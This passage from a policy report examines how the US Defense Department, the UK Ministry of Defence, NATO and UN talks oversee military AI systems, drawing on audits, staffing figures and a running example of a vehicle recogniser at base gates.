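|---|---|---|
| A clear duty | An order makes the office responsible for acting on error reports | The report goes from desk to desk |
| Access to information | Staff can see the pictures, marks and model versions from every base | Nobody can tell whether other gates have the fault |
| Technical skill | Somebody can tell a bad model from a dirty camera | Staff have to believe the contractor |
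| Independence | Nobody in the office loses a promotion if the recogniser is late | Bad news gets milder on its way up |
| Power to pause or change a system | The office can withdraw a version from all forty gates the same day | The office sends advice, which a busy commander may ignore |
| A record of past lessons | A new officer can look up what went wrong with the last version | The next project repeats the mistake |

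An office, unlike a thermostat, needs independence because its staff have careers to protect, and a written record because they move to other jobs after a few years. The six are hard to combine. People inside the army can read the logs and stop the software, but they usually want it to succeed. Outsiders can be blunter, but they may need permission to see the logs and can rarely stop the software.

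### The American AI office

The US Department of Defense wants its Responsible AI approach to speed up adoption as well as apply its five ethical principles. According to GAO's October 2026 audit, the theory is that people use AI sooner if they trust it. A 2022 plan assigned 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes, to particular organisations. The department's central AI office, CDAO, writes the guidance. The "components", which include the armed services and the defence agencies, carry it out and have to find their own staff and money.

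Three parts of CDAO share the central work. The Responsible AI Division promotes testing and monitoring and tries to streamline rules that hold up adoption. The Policy Branch compares uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps and risks. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from across the department and share them.

By February 2026 the department had counted 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes. A 2023 memorandum had authorised ten Responsible AI posts, but only three were filled that month, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That is 126 known uses per staff member. Even with all ten posts filled, each person would have about 38, so the division could never know every system well and has to depend on what the components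 tell it.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist and that officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while CDAO was restructuring. GAO does not identify the seven empty posts, so outsiders cannot tell which skills are missing.

CDAO's records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished in April 2026, so 35, or about 55%, were complete. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's own targets of 56% by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The department was still one line short of its 2024 target, and to meet the 2026 target it would have had to finish 19 of the remaining 29 by the end of September.

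These percentages measure activity, and completing a line may only mean publishing a memorandum. Bureaucracy Times reports that CDAO had developed no measure of whether Responsible AI was becoming established. Some of the unfinished lines may no longer be worth finishing, since the plan predates the first popular chatbots.

The components are supposed to discuss shared problems in the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work had taken priority, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four components said that collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. For example, the Air Force was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what other components did. The council has resumed meeting, but GAO warns that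 it could lapse again because it has no charter that sets its responsibilities or how often it meets.

The DoD Inspector General (2024) found that the deputy secretary of defense had ordered a charter for CDAO by June 2022, but that it was still a draft two years later. Staff blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of people to publish policy. Officials inside and outside CDAO said the lack of policy had caused confusion about the office's role. The department has since issued the charter.

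CDAO now has a formal duty, but the division lacks staff and complete information. Its independence is doubtful because the same few people are supposed to both insist on rigorous testing and remove rules that slow adoption. CDAO's power is also limited. The 2022 plan makes CDAO responsible for guidance and the components responsible for execution, and the inspector general's report describes CDAO's Responsible AI toolkit as voluntary. Senior officials approve autonomous weapons under a separate directive, but many of the 378 uses probably fall outside it. The board created under the January 2026 strategy can waive testing and contracting requirements that are not set by law, so for many systems headquarters may find it easier to lift a safeguard than to enforce one.

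### Ten uses, one from each component

The auditors also surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition.

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the component taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | All ten had |
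| Has it set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps in its guidance to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four reported none |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |

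Nine components had a committee or were forming one, but at most six had a matching requirement. This is understandable because setting up a committee is easier than writing a testable requirement, but a committee has little to do without a requirement to compare a system against.

The three "don't know" answers could mean that nobody had planned any monitoring, or that the officials who filled in the survey didn't work with the people who had planned it. In both cases, the officials should have known whether a system was being monitored but didn't.

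Some components reported obstacles. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the riskiest work presumably happens. The Air Force reported a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of industry partners' proprietary models. More central staff would not solve the Air Force's problem unless its contracts also gave it access to that information.

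As GAO cautions, this sample cannot represent the whole department. It covers fewer than 3% of known uses. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%. The answers are also the components' own descriptions. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, almost entirely during the council's long break, although the summaries of the ten cases include information up to March 2026.

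GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter defining its roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations, but they were still open in late October, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce.

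A charter would clarify the council's duty, and more staff would add expertise. But neither change would give anyone the power to stop a faulty system, and neither would separate the people who check AI from the people who promote it.

### The move under the research chief

CDAO's place in the hierarchy has changed repeatedly. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, started in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. From its creation, CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-highest official. On 14 August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion".

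Feinberg argued in his memorandum that the move would put AI strategy, development and implementation under one official, connect research more closely with use in the field, and make clear who pays for the department's shared AI platforms. Supporters expected it to bring AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster. Having the same boss for CDAO and the department's researchers should also help with feedback from the field, such as a unit's report that a model fails in snow.

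Critics thought the move would weaken the office. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said it would signal to the force that AI was not a priority, whatever the intention. Others feared new bureaucratic barriers. A precedent is the Defense Innovation Unit, which also once reported to the research chief. Senior defence officials reportedly said the arrangement "impeded its influence", and Congress later ordered that the unit's director report directly to the secretary.

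Both sides mostly argued about how fast the department would adopt AI. For oversight, access to the department's leaders matters most when CDAO disagrees with a powerful service. Suppose CDAO wants the army to withdraw the recogniser and the army refuses. Before the move, CDAO could take the dispute straight to the deputy secretary. Now it first has to persuade an under secretary whose main job is to develop new technology. The under secretary also gives one of the three approvals that an autonomous weapon needs before formal development, and so could be a strong ally if persuaded.

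The timing does not support blaming the move for everything that went wrong, because the council had stopped meeting months earlier and resumed in the month of the move. Officials do, however, link the empty posts to the restructuring that followed the move. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order an independent study of how different reporting lines affect the department's ability to field AI safely and quickly. Such a study would probably settle more questions than another reorganisation would.

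### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires each of its main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that its AI projects have suitable checks in place. People who run medium- or high-risk projects must tell this officer about them. Each organisation's board must also send one of the ministry's most senior officials a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

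The directive also covers handovers, when knowledge is easily lost. When the recogniser passes from its developers to the army, the outgoing senior officer must ensure the army has people accountable for it. The army's senior officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. A record of known faults is more likely to survive the transfer if someone has to sign for them.

MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the first yearly statements, lists 17 organisations with a senior officer, from the Army to the oil pipeline agency. The ministry says its implementation of responsible AI is "at a formative stage". Most of the organisations knew what AI they had, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The biggest difficulty, raised in every statement, was finding enough suitably qualified and experienced people. Some organisations also wanted more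 consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned of duplicated work where an organisation lacks the skill to buy AI well.

The ministry states that senior officers set up the structures through which other people should build, test, certify and deploy systems properly. The officers do not do the first three themselves, and they are not responsible for deployment. That may be sensible for a general with many other duties, but it means a senior officer's signature is evidence about a process and only indirectly about a recogniser.

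JSP 936 goes further than the American plan on stopping a system. If AI presents unacceptable ethical risks, its development or deployment must stop until people can manage those risks. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone at the appropriate level reviews it. But the paragraph that sets these requirements does not name who must give the order, so at the base gate, the commander, the project's owner and the senior officer could each wait for one of the others to act.

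The arrangement is also weaker on independence and speed. The senior officers belong to the organisations whose AI they oversee, and the published summary relies on those organisations' own statements. It gives no figures for AI systems in use, incidents or halted projects. A contractor who updates the recogniser every two weeks would produce 26 versions between yearly statements. A statement can therefore show whether the army has a way to handle updates, but not whether a particular update is safe.

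The report suggests appointing working-level Responsible AI officers who can take problems to the senior officer, which would help with speed. Some organisations have had success with this. Such an officer in a unit could pass on warnings, teach colleagues about AI and report incidents, much as safety officers do. A guard with a complaint about lorries would then have somebody nearby to tell.

Outside advice comes from the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021. Its members include academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems and a founder of the campaign group Article 36. According to MOD's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February. The ministry was reorganising and had not yet confirmed a future chair. Members asked to meet more often, and officials promised a schedule. The British panel and the American council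 were both inactive for months, and a fixed calendar would have made these gaps easier to notice.

The panel can advise on policy but has no authority over particular systems. Critics want firmer limits. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) quotes an earlier description of JSP 936 as "a doctrine of process, not prohibition". *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence and published in October, raised concerns about secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) made a similar appeal that month. The ministry argues in JSP 936 that a list of banned systems would not be possible, because whether a system is acceptable depends on how it works and not on what it does. That reasoning suits a recogniser, which can be safe on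 one road and dangerous on another, but it is less convincing for uses that critics think no design could make acceptable.

### NATO and Dutch bodies

In November 2024, when the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI and advice on managing risk. A British senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. A shared certificate could save allies with similar rules from repeating the same checks.

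But a certificate, like any single approval, covers only the version that somebody examined. Allies that share a recogniser therefore need to tell each other when they retrain it or find a fault. NATO's board would be well placed to collect these notices, though JSP 936 mentions only the standard and the advice. Since each ally commands its own forces, an alliance body would probably still depend on national officers to switch a system off.

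The Netherlands has contributed more to the theory of these loops than to the design of an office to run them. The SOTEF model does not specify which office would direct reviews, and the ELSA Lab for defence is a research project with no authority over commanders. Even a stronger office in The Hague could not by itself add the lessons of one mission to the next mandate when the UN or NATO writes that mandate.

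### The integrator

Integrators do much of the daily work of a feedback loop. They fit a system into an existing organisation, and they appear on few organisation charts. Müller and colleagues include project managers, systems engineers, lawyers and screen design experts in this group. For the recogniser, the integrator would tell the contractor that harvest brings farm lorries and explain to the commander that most marks will be false alarms.

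Müller and colleagues give an example in which the software worked and nobody broke its encryption. In 2025, senior American officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had saved the journalist's number under another person's name after an automatic suggestion. The officials should not have used Signal for this at all, but Müller and colleagues think trained integrators would have spotted the danger in a phone that changes its own address book.

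Integrators have to understand two sides that want different things. When American officers tested a planning aid in 2003, they kept asking for one simple way to enter information, although the task required something more complex. An integrator who agrees to such a request may hide details that matter, but if the integrator refuses, a powerful user may ignore the approved system and turn to a public chatbot.

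Of the six needs, integrators usually do well on information and skill but badly on independence and power. Their users may be generals or ministers, who can overrule them and can dismiss those who are outside consultants. Müller and colleagues warn that such differences in rank can lead staff to keep quiet about problems. Few universities teach the job, so engineers often start it knowing little about military decisions or the law.

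The article recommends better education and treating integration as a safety-critical profession instead of a junior technical job. It also lists ten areas for integrators to work through, from whether AI suits the task at all to what to do if it fails. The article is about decisions to go to war, and it tests the list only on an imagined government that adopts an ordinary language model, so it doesn't measure how much integrators help. Decisions at a gate are more frequent and easier to check than decisions to go to war, so an integrator's job should be easier there. An army could strengthen the position cheaply by letting integrators report faults to someone outside the user's chain of command, as the British unit-level officers can do through their senior officer.

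### Central or local control

A central office can see patterns that no single base would notice. It can also pool scarce experts and stop each service from writing its own definitions. The Air Force's trouble during the council's break shows the harm in leaving components to work alone, and the request for consistent contract terms in the British statements also supports having a central office.

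The services, though, know their own roads, ships and aircraft, and can act sooner than a central office. Several British organisations have adapted the ministry's central assurance framework to their own work, and the ministry reports that this makes checks more relevant and easier to build into a project. The danger is that a service judges a system it badly wants, but a central office may not be more neutral, since headquarters may be under even more pressure to show progress with AI.

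Who can stop a system should probably depend on how far the fault reaches. A commander should be able to switch off the recogniser at one gate without asking anyone. If the fault lies in the model, the central office should be able to withdraw that version from all forty gates. Some commanders might then lose software that works well on their roads, so the office would need to let them argue for an exception, with local error rates as evidence. The office would also need a list of who uses which version, and the American count of 378 uses suggests that even a basic list is hard to complete.

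### Internal review or outside scrutiny

Internal reviewers can see classified logs and reach a decision in days, while auditors take much longer. GAO's Responsible AI audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, long enough for a recognition model updated every two weeks to go through more than fifty versions. Audits are therefore better suited to discovering that a council has stopped meeting than to catching a faulty model.

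Auditors and inspectors have had some success in getting the department to complete plans and review its strategy. After a GAO recommendation, CDAO set up a yearly check on whether the department's AI strategy needs revising. CDAO also approved an overdue implementation plan while the inspector general was finishing the 2024 evaluation. Staffing has moved more slowly. GAO's recommendation to set a timeline for defining the AI workforce was still open in September 2025. The department had said it needed extra money to carry out the recommendation in full, and had sent no further information for a year. These few cases suggest that outside reviewers can get a plan written more easily than they can get the department to make progress on staffing. But they do not prove that the reviewers caused the changes, since officials may already have been working on them.

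The inspector general's office falls between the two. It belongs to the department and can read secret material, but it chooses what to publish and does not run the programmes it examines. Like GAO, it makes recommendations and leaves the department to act on them.

Legislators have powers that auditors lack, as Congress showed when it changed the Defense Innovation Unit's reporting line by law. They could do the same for CDAO, or set the council's meeting schedule by law. In Britain, the House of Commons Defence Committee examines the ministry's spending, administration and policy. It published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025, and the government replied in April, according to UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2023). The ministry's report on its senior officers later referred readers to that reply for details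 on training. But legislators have little time and often little technical knowledge, and they depend on others for information, as the unpublished findings on the Minab strike have shown.

Each kind of reviewer could make up for another's weakness. Internal staff would investigate faults and pause systems, and an inspector would examine a random sample of their decisions, including decisions to leave a system running. The legislature would receive a yearly count of pauses, with the reason for each and the time the repair took. A ministry with hundreds of AI systems and no pauses in a year would then have to explain whether its systems had worked that well or nobody had felt able to stop one.

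## How field experience changes policy and international rules

Suppose the legislature's yearly count shows that thirty of the army's forty bases paused the vehicle recogniser at harvest time. Retraining the software on more pictures of lorries would correct the system under the existing rules. Legislators could also change the rules, for example by requiring senior approval for software that marks vehicles for an armed guard, as is required for many autonomous weapons. The organisational theorist Chris Argyris called the first kind of change single-loop learning and the second double-loop learning. A thermostat can do only the first, because a person has to set its target temperature.

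Investigators can often tell what kind of change an incident calls for by checking whether people followed the rules. If a driver died after a contractor skipped a required test, the army should start by enforcing the test requirement. If the driver died even though everyone complied, the rule itself is suspect. A rule that people constantly break may also be at fault, since they may have no practical way to follow it.

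Rules ought to change more slowly than software. One rule covers many systems, so a mistake in it spreads widely, and officials planning a five-year purchase need to know what it will have to comply with. Ukraine's defence ministry can change a target's point value within weeks because it sets the values and holds the strike records. Legislators and diplomats have to get their evidence from others, who may not want to share it.

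### Six years of American policy

| Date | Change in US policy | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | The defence secretary adopts five ethical principles | New technology, and unease about military AI at technology companies |
| May 2021 | The deputy secretary keeps the principles and adds six tenets for applying them | A new administration, and principles too general to act on |
| June 2022 | A plan divides the work into 64 lines of effort | The need to assign tasks, and a belief that trust speeds adoption |
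| January 2023 | The department revises its directive on autonomous weapons | The directive's age, and advances in AI |
| January 2026 | A new strategy puts speed first | A change of government, rivalry with other powers, and generative AI |

The principles followed a public dispute over Maven. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the project, and Google let the contract lapse. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, consulted experts and the public for more than a year before it proposed the principles in 2019.

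The Biden administration kept the principles that the first Trump administration had adopted. Its 2021 memorandum, which GAO describes as the start of the department's Responsible AI approach, added tenets on governance, soldiers' trust, the product life cycle, requirements, outside partners and the workforce.

The department revised the directive in 2023 partly because it has to renew, revise or cancel a directive within ten years, and the previous version dated from 2012. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) point out in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that the update added requirements for transparency, so that the relevant staff can audit and understand a system. The "traceable" principle had called for much the same in February 2020, so it took almost three years to turn that principle into a rule about weapons.

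Little public evidence suggests that field experience prompted any of the five changes, though classified lessons may have played a part. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 may be an exception, because its clause against unapproved changes by suppliers came just over three months after the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed. If the dispute prompted that clause, policy probably changed quickly because the department itself felt wronged. The findings on the Minab strike, by contrast, concern harm to foreign civilians, and outsiders cannot use them to argue for a different rule until the Pentagon publishes them.

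CDAO's policy reviews, which it runs as interagency "sandboxes", are a less visible channel for such evidence. If these reviews repeatedly showed that a directive did not cover the software soldiers were using, the department would have good reason to revise it. The department could decide in advance how many such findings would lead it to reconsider a policy.

### The January 2026 strategy

The strategy calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing. It sets new timelines for development and directs the department to measure how new AI affects missions. In the 2022 plan, "Responsible AI" described how the department itself should design, test and use AI. According to GAO, the strategy extends the term to the demand for models without suppliers' usage limits.

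Kane and Chaudhry trace the strategy to two White House documents, an April 2025 executive order on faster defence purchasing and the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

Supporters can point to rivals' heavy investment in military AI, as well as the danger of leaving soldiers without a useful weapon. Many of the barriers were the department's own rules, which no law required, and even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, think removing them was long overdue. Speed can also produce feedback, because soldiers who receive a model within 30 days of its release can report its faults much sooner than if it spent a year in review. The strategy's priority projects were supposed to work this way, with small teams competing and quickly revising their products in near-operational settings.

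Kane and Chaudhry object that the department has done only the easier half of the job. They argue that military competition depends more on how widely a force can use a technology than on who fields the most advanced version first. Wide use requires trained staff, clear policies and enough people to evaluate the models. The strategy's 30-day rule left the method to later guidance.

Generating targets faster also produces more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A 1% error rate would have meant about ten wrong targets that day. The program has since reached 5,000 targets a day, according to a book they cite. At that pace, the same error rate would mean fifty wrong targets a day.

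The 2022 plan presented good checks as a way to speed adoption by building trust, while the 2026 strategy blamed checks for slowing it. Both could be partly right. The department could test this by recording how long each system waited for approval and how many people still used it six months later. If approvals were quick but use faded, distrust was probably the bigger obstacle. The demonstrations that the department failed to hold by July could also have shown whether the strategy was working.

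### How one army's lessons could help another

If an allied army bought the same recogniser, its lawyers could save time by learning which conditions the first army's lawyers had attached to the gate gun. Its guards would benefit from a one-line warning about harvest traffic. Testers in both countries could agree on how to count a false mark, so that a 1% error rate meant the same thing in each, and buyers could compare the contract clauses that had got faults repaired.

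Persi Paoli and Afina describe the tools that ministries already use to spread knowledge internally, including procurement rules, doctrine, logbooks and after-action reviews. They want ministries to apply these tools to AI now, because the current geopolitical situation makes new treaties difficult. But they observe that states' internal rules converge only where this brings a military advantage, as it may within an alliance. An army therefore has more reason to warn an ally about the lorries than to warn a neutral country, even if the neutral country's civilians face the same danger.

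Sharing lessons abroad raises the same worries about enemies and trade secrets as publishing them at home. It also brings a legal risk, since a government that describes an unlawful strike may be giving evidence to a court. Data can also be useful in bargaining, as Ukraine's combat footage is. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest keeping the full text of military AI doctrine secret and releasing a short, unclassified summary. That would not remove the legal risk, since even a brief admission could matter in court.

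Some lessons reach international bodies through the people who join them. The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the first summit in 2023. Its members included Michael Horowitz, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. In *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission thanks ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom for their comments. It lists none from the United States, Russia or China, so those countries' experience probably reached the commission mainly through individuals.

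The commission's central proposal is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start, and into the armed forces that will use it. The report contains three guiding principles, five core recommendations, and guidance for states and companies on each stage of a system's life cycle. It also proposes red lines on the use of AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. A rule that reserves these decisions for humans does not depend on a model's error rate, so better models would not make it obsolete. Guidance on testing does need regular revision, and the commission cannot require any state to adopt it.

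### Where the talks stand at the end of 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. A group of governmental experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the group's Dutch chair called the agreed elements "a monumental result" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). The elements include measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life cycle. Austria replied that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) took a similar view but considered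 the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

Governments also disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, finds another uncertainty in the description of an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could help select a target. If the gate gun could fire by itself, the recogniser's camera might then need a weapons review, even on days when a guard gave every order.

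In November, seven states asked the CCW's review conference to start negotiating a binding protocol. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key passages in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group, but Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, also reports that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words and that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

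The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

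The UN General Assembly's process covers military AI more broadly, so it can address both autonomous weapons and software that advises commanders. Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for informal consultations in June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the recent UN discussions as a new forum for global norms. Informal consultations cannot themselves bind anyone, but states can use them to compare incident reports and testing methods.

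The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain also produce voluntary commitments. The first two took place in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Only about a third of the countries attending the third summit endorsed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### What the texts require

| Text | Legal force | Life-cycle measures |
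|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Binds parties to Additional Protocol I | Requires legal review of new weapons, from study to adoption |
| CCW experts' draft of December 2025 | None | Encourages reviews, tests and training; would require internal investigation of possible violations |
| General Assembly Resolution 79/239 | Recommendation | Refers to the whole life cycle but imposes no duties |
| Global Commission's report | Advice | Offers guidance to states and companies |
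| US Directive 3000.09 | Binds the department | Requires tests, legal review and monitoring |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Binds the ministry | Requires some measures and recommends others |

The December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows that states were ready to make little of the life cycle compulsory, even before the September changes. Under it, states "should" test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators, guard against automation bias, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets or what effects it has. The review provision resembles the American test for re-approval.

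Under the draft, states "must" investigate incidents, but this duty covers only autonomous weapons and possible violations of the law of war, so a near miss at the gate would fall outside it. The draft also calls for "internal" mechanisms, so a state would not have to tell other states what it had learned. It encourages states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and suppliers' proprietary information.

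The most detailed duties are therefore in national texts, which the government that wrote them can rewrite or waive.

### Are treaties too slow?

Brazil's ambassador said in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A contractor that updates the recogniser every two weeks will release 52 versions during the experts' new two-year mandate. That pace is a good reason to leave error rates and test methods to ministries, which can revise them faster than a treaty can be amended. It is a weaker reason to have no treaty, because a duty to review any change in how a weapon selects targets would apply however many versions were released.

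National rules have a different weakness in that competition between states can discourage testing. Suppose two rivals would rather both test new weapons for three months than both skip the tests. Each may still skip them, either to gain a lead or because it expects the other to do so. American policy reflects some of this pressure. The 2020 principles remain in force, but competition with other powers helped to justify a strategy that lets officials waive tests.

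A common rule could allow both rivals to slow down, as long as each could check what the other was doing. Checking is difficult with software. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, but not whether a drone needs an operator's permission to fire.

Rivalry between states threatens some safeguards more than others. An army has its own reasons to find out whether its recognition software misses attackers, because its soldiers will die if that happens, but it has less reason to count how often the software mistakes foreign civilians for attackers. Common rules would probably add most by protecting those civilians.

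Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider a process outside the CCW. After the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada and other governments took this route and agreed a separate treaty in about 14 months. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and some European countries have recently withdrawn because of Russian threats, as ThePrint noted in March. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also come quickly but without the states most involved in the race. Its members could still agree to exchange incident reports and test methods without Russian or US consent.
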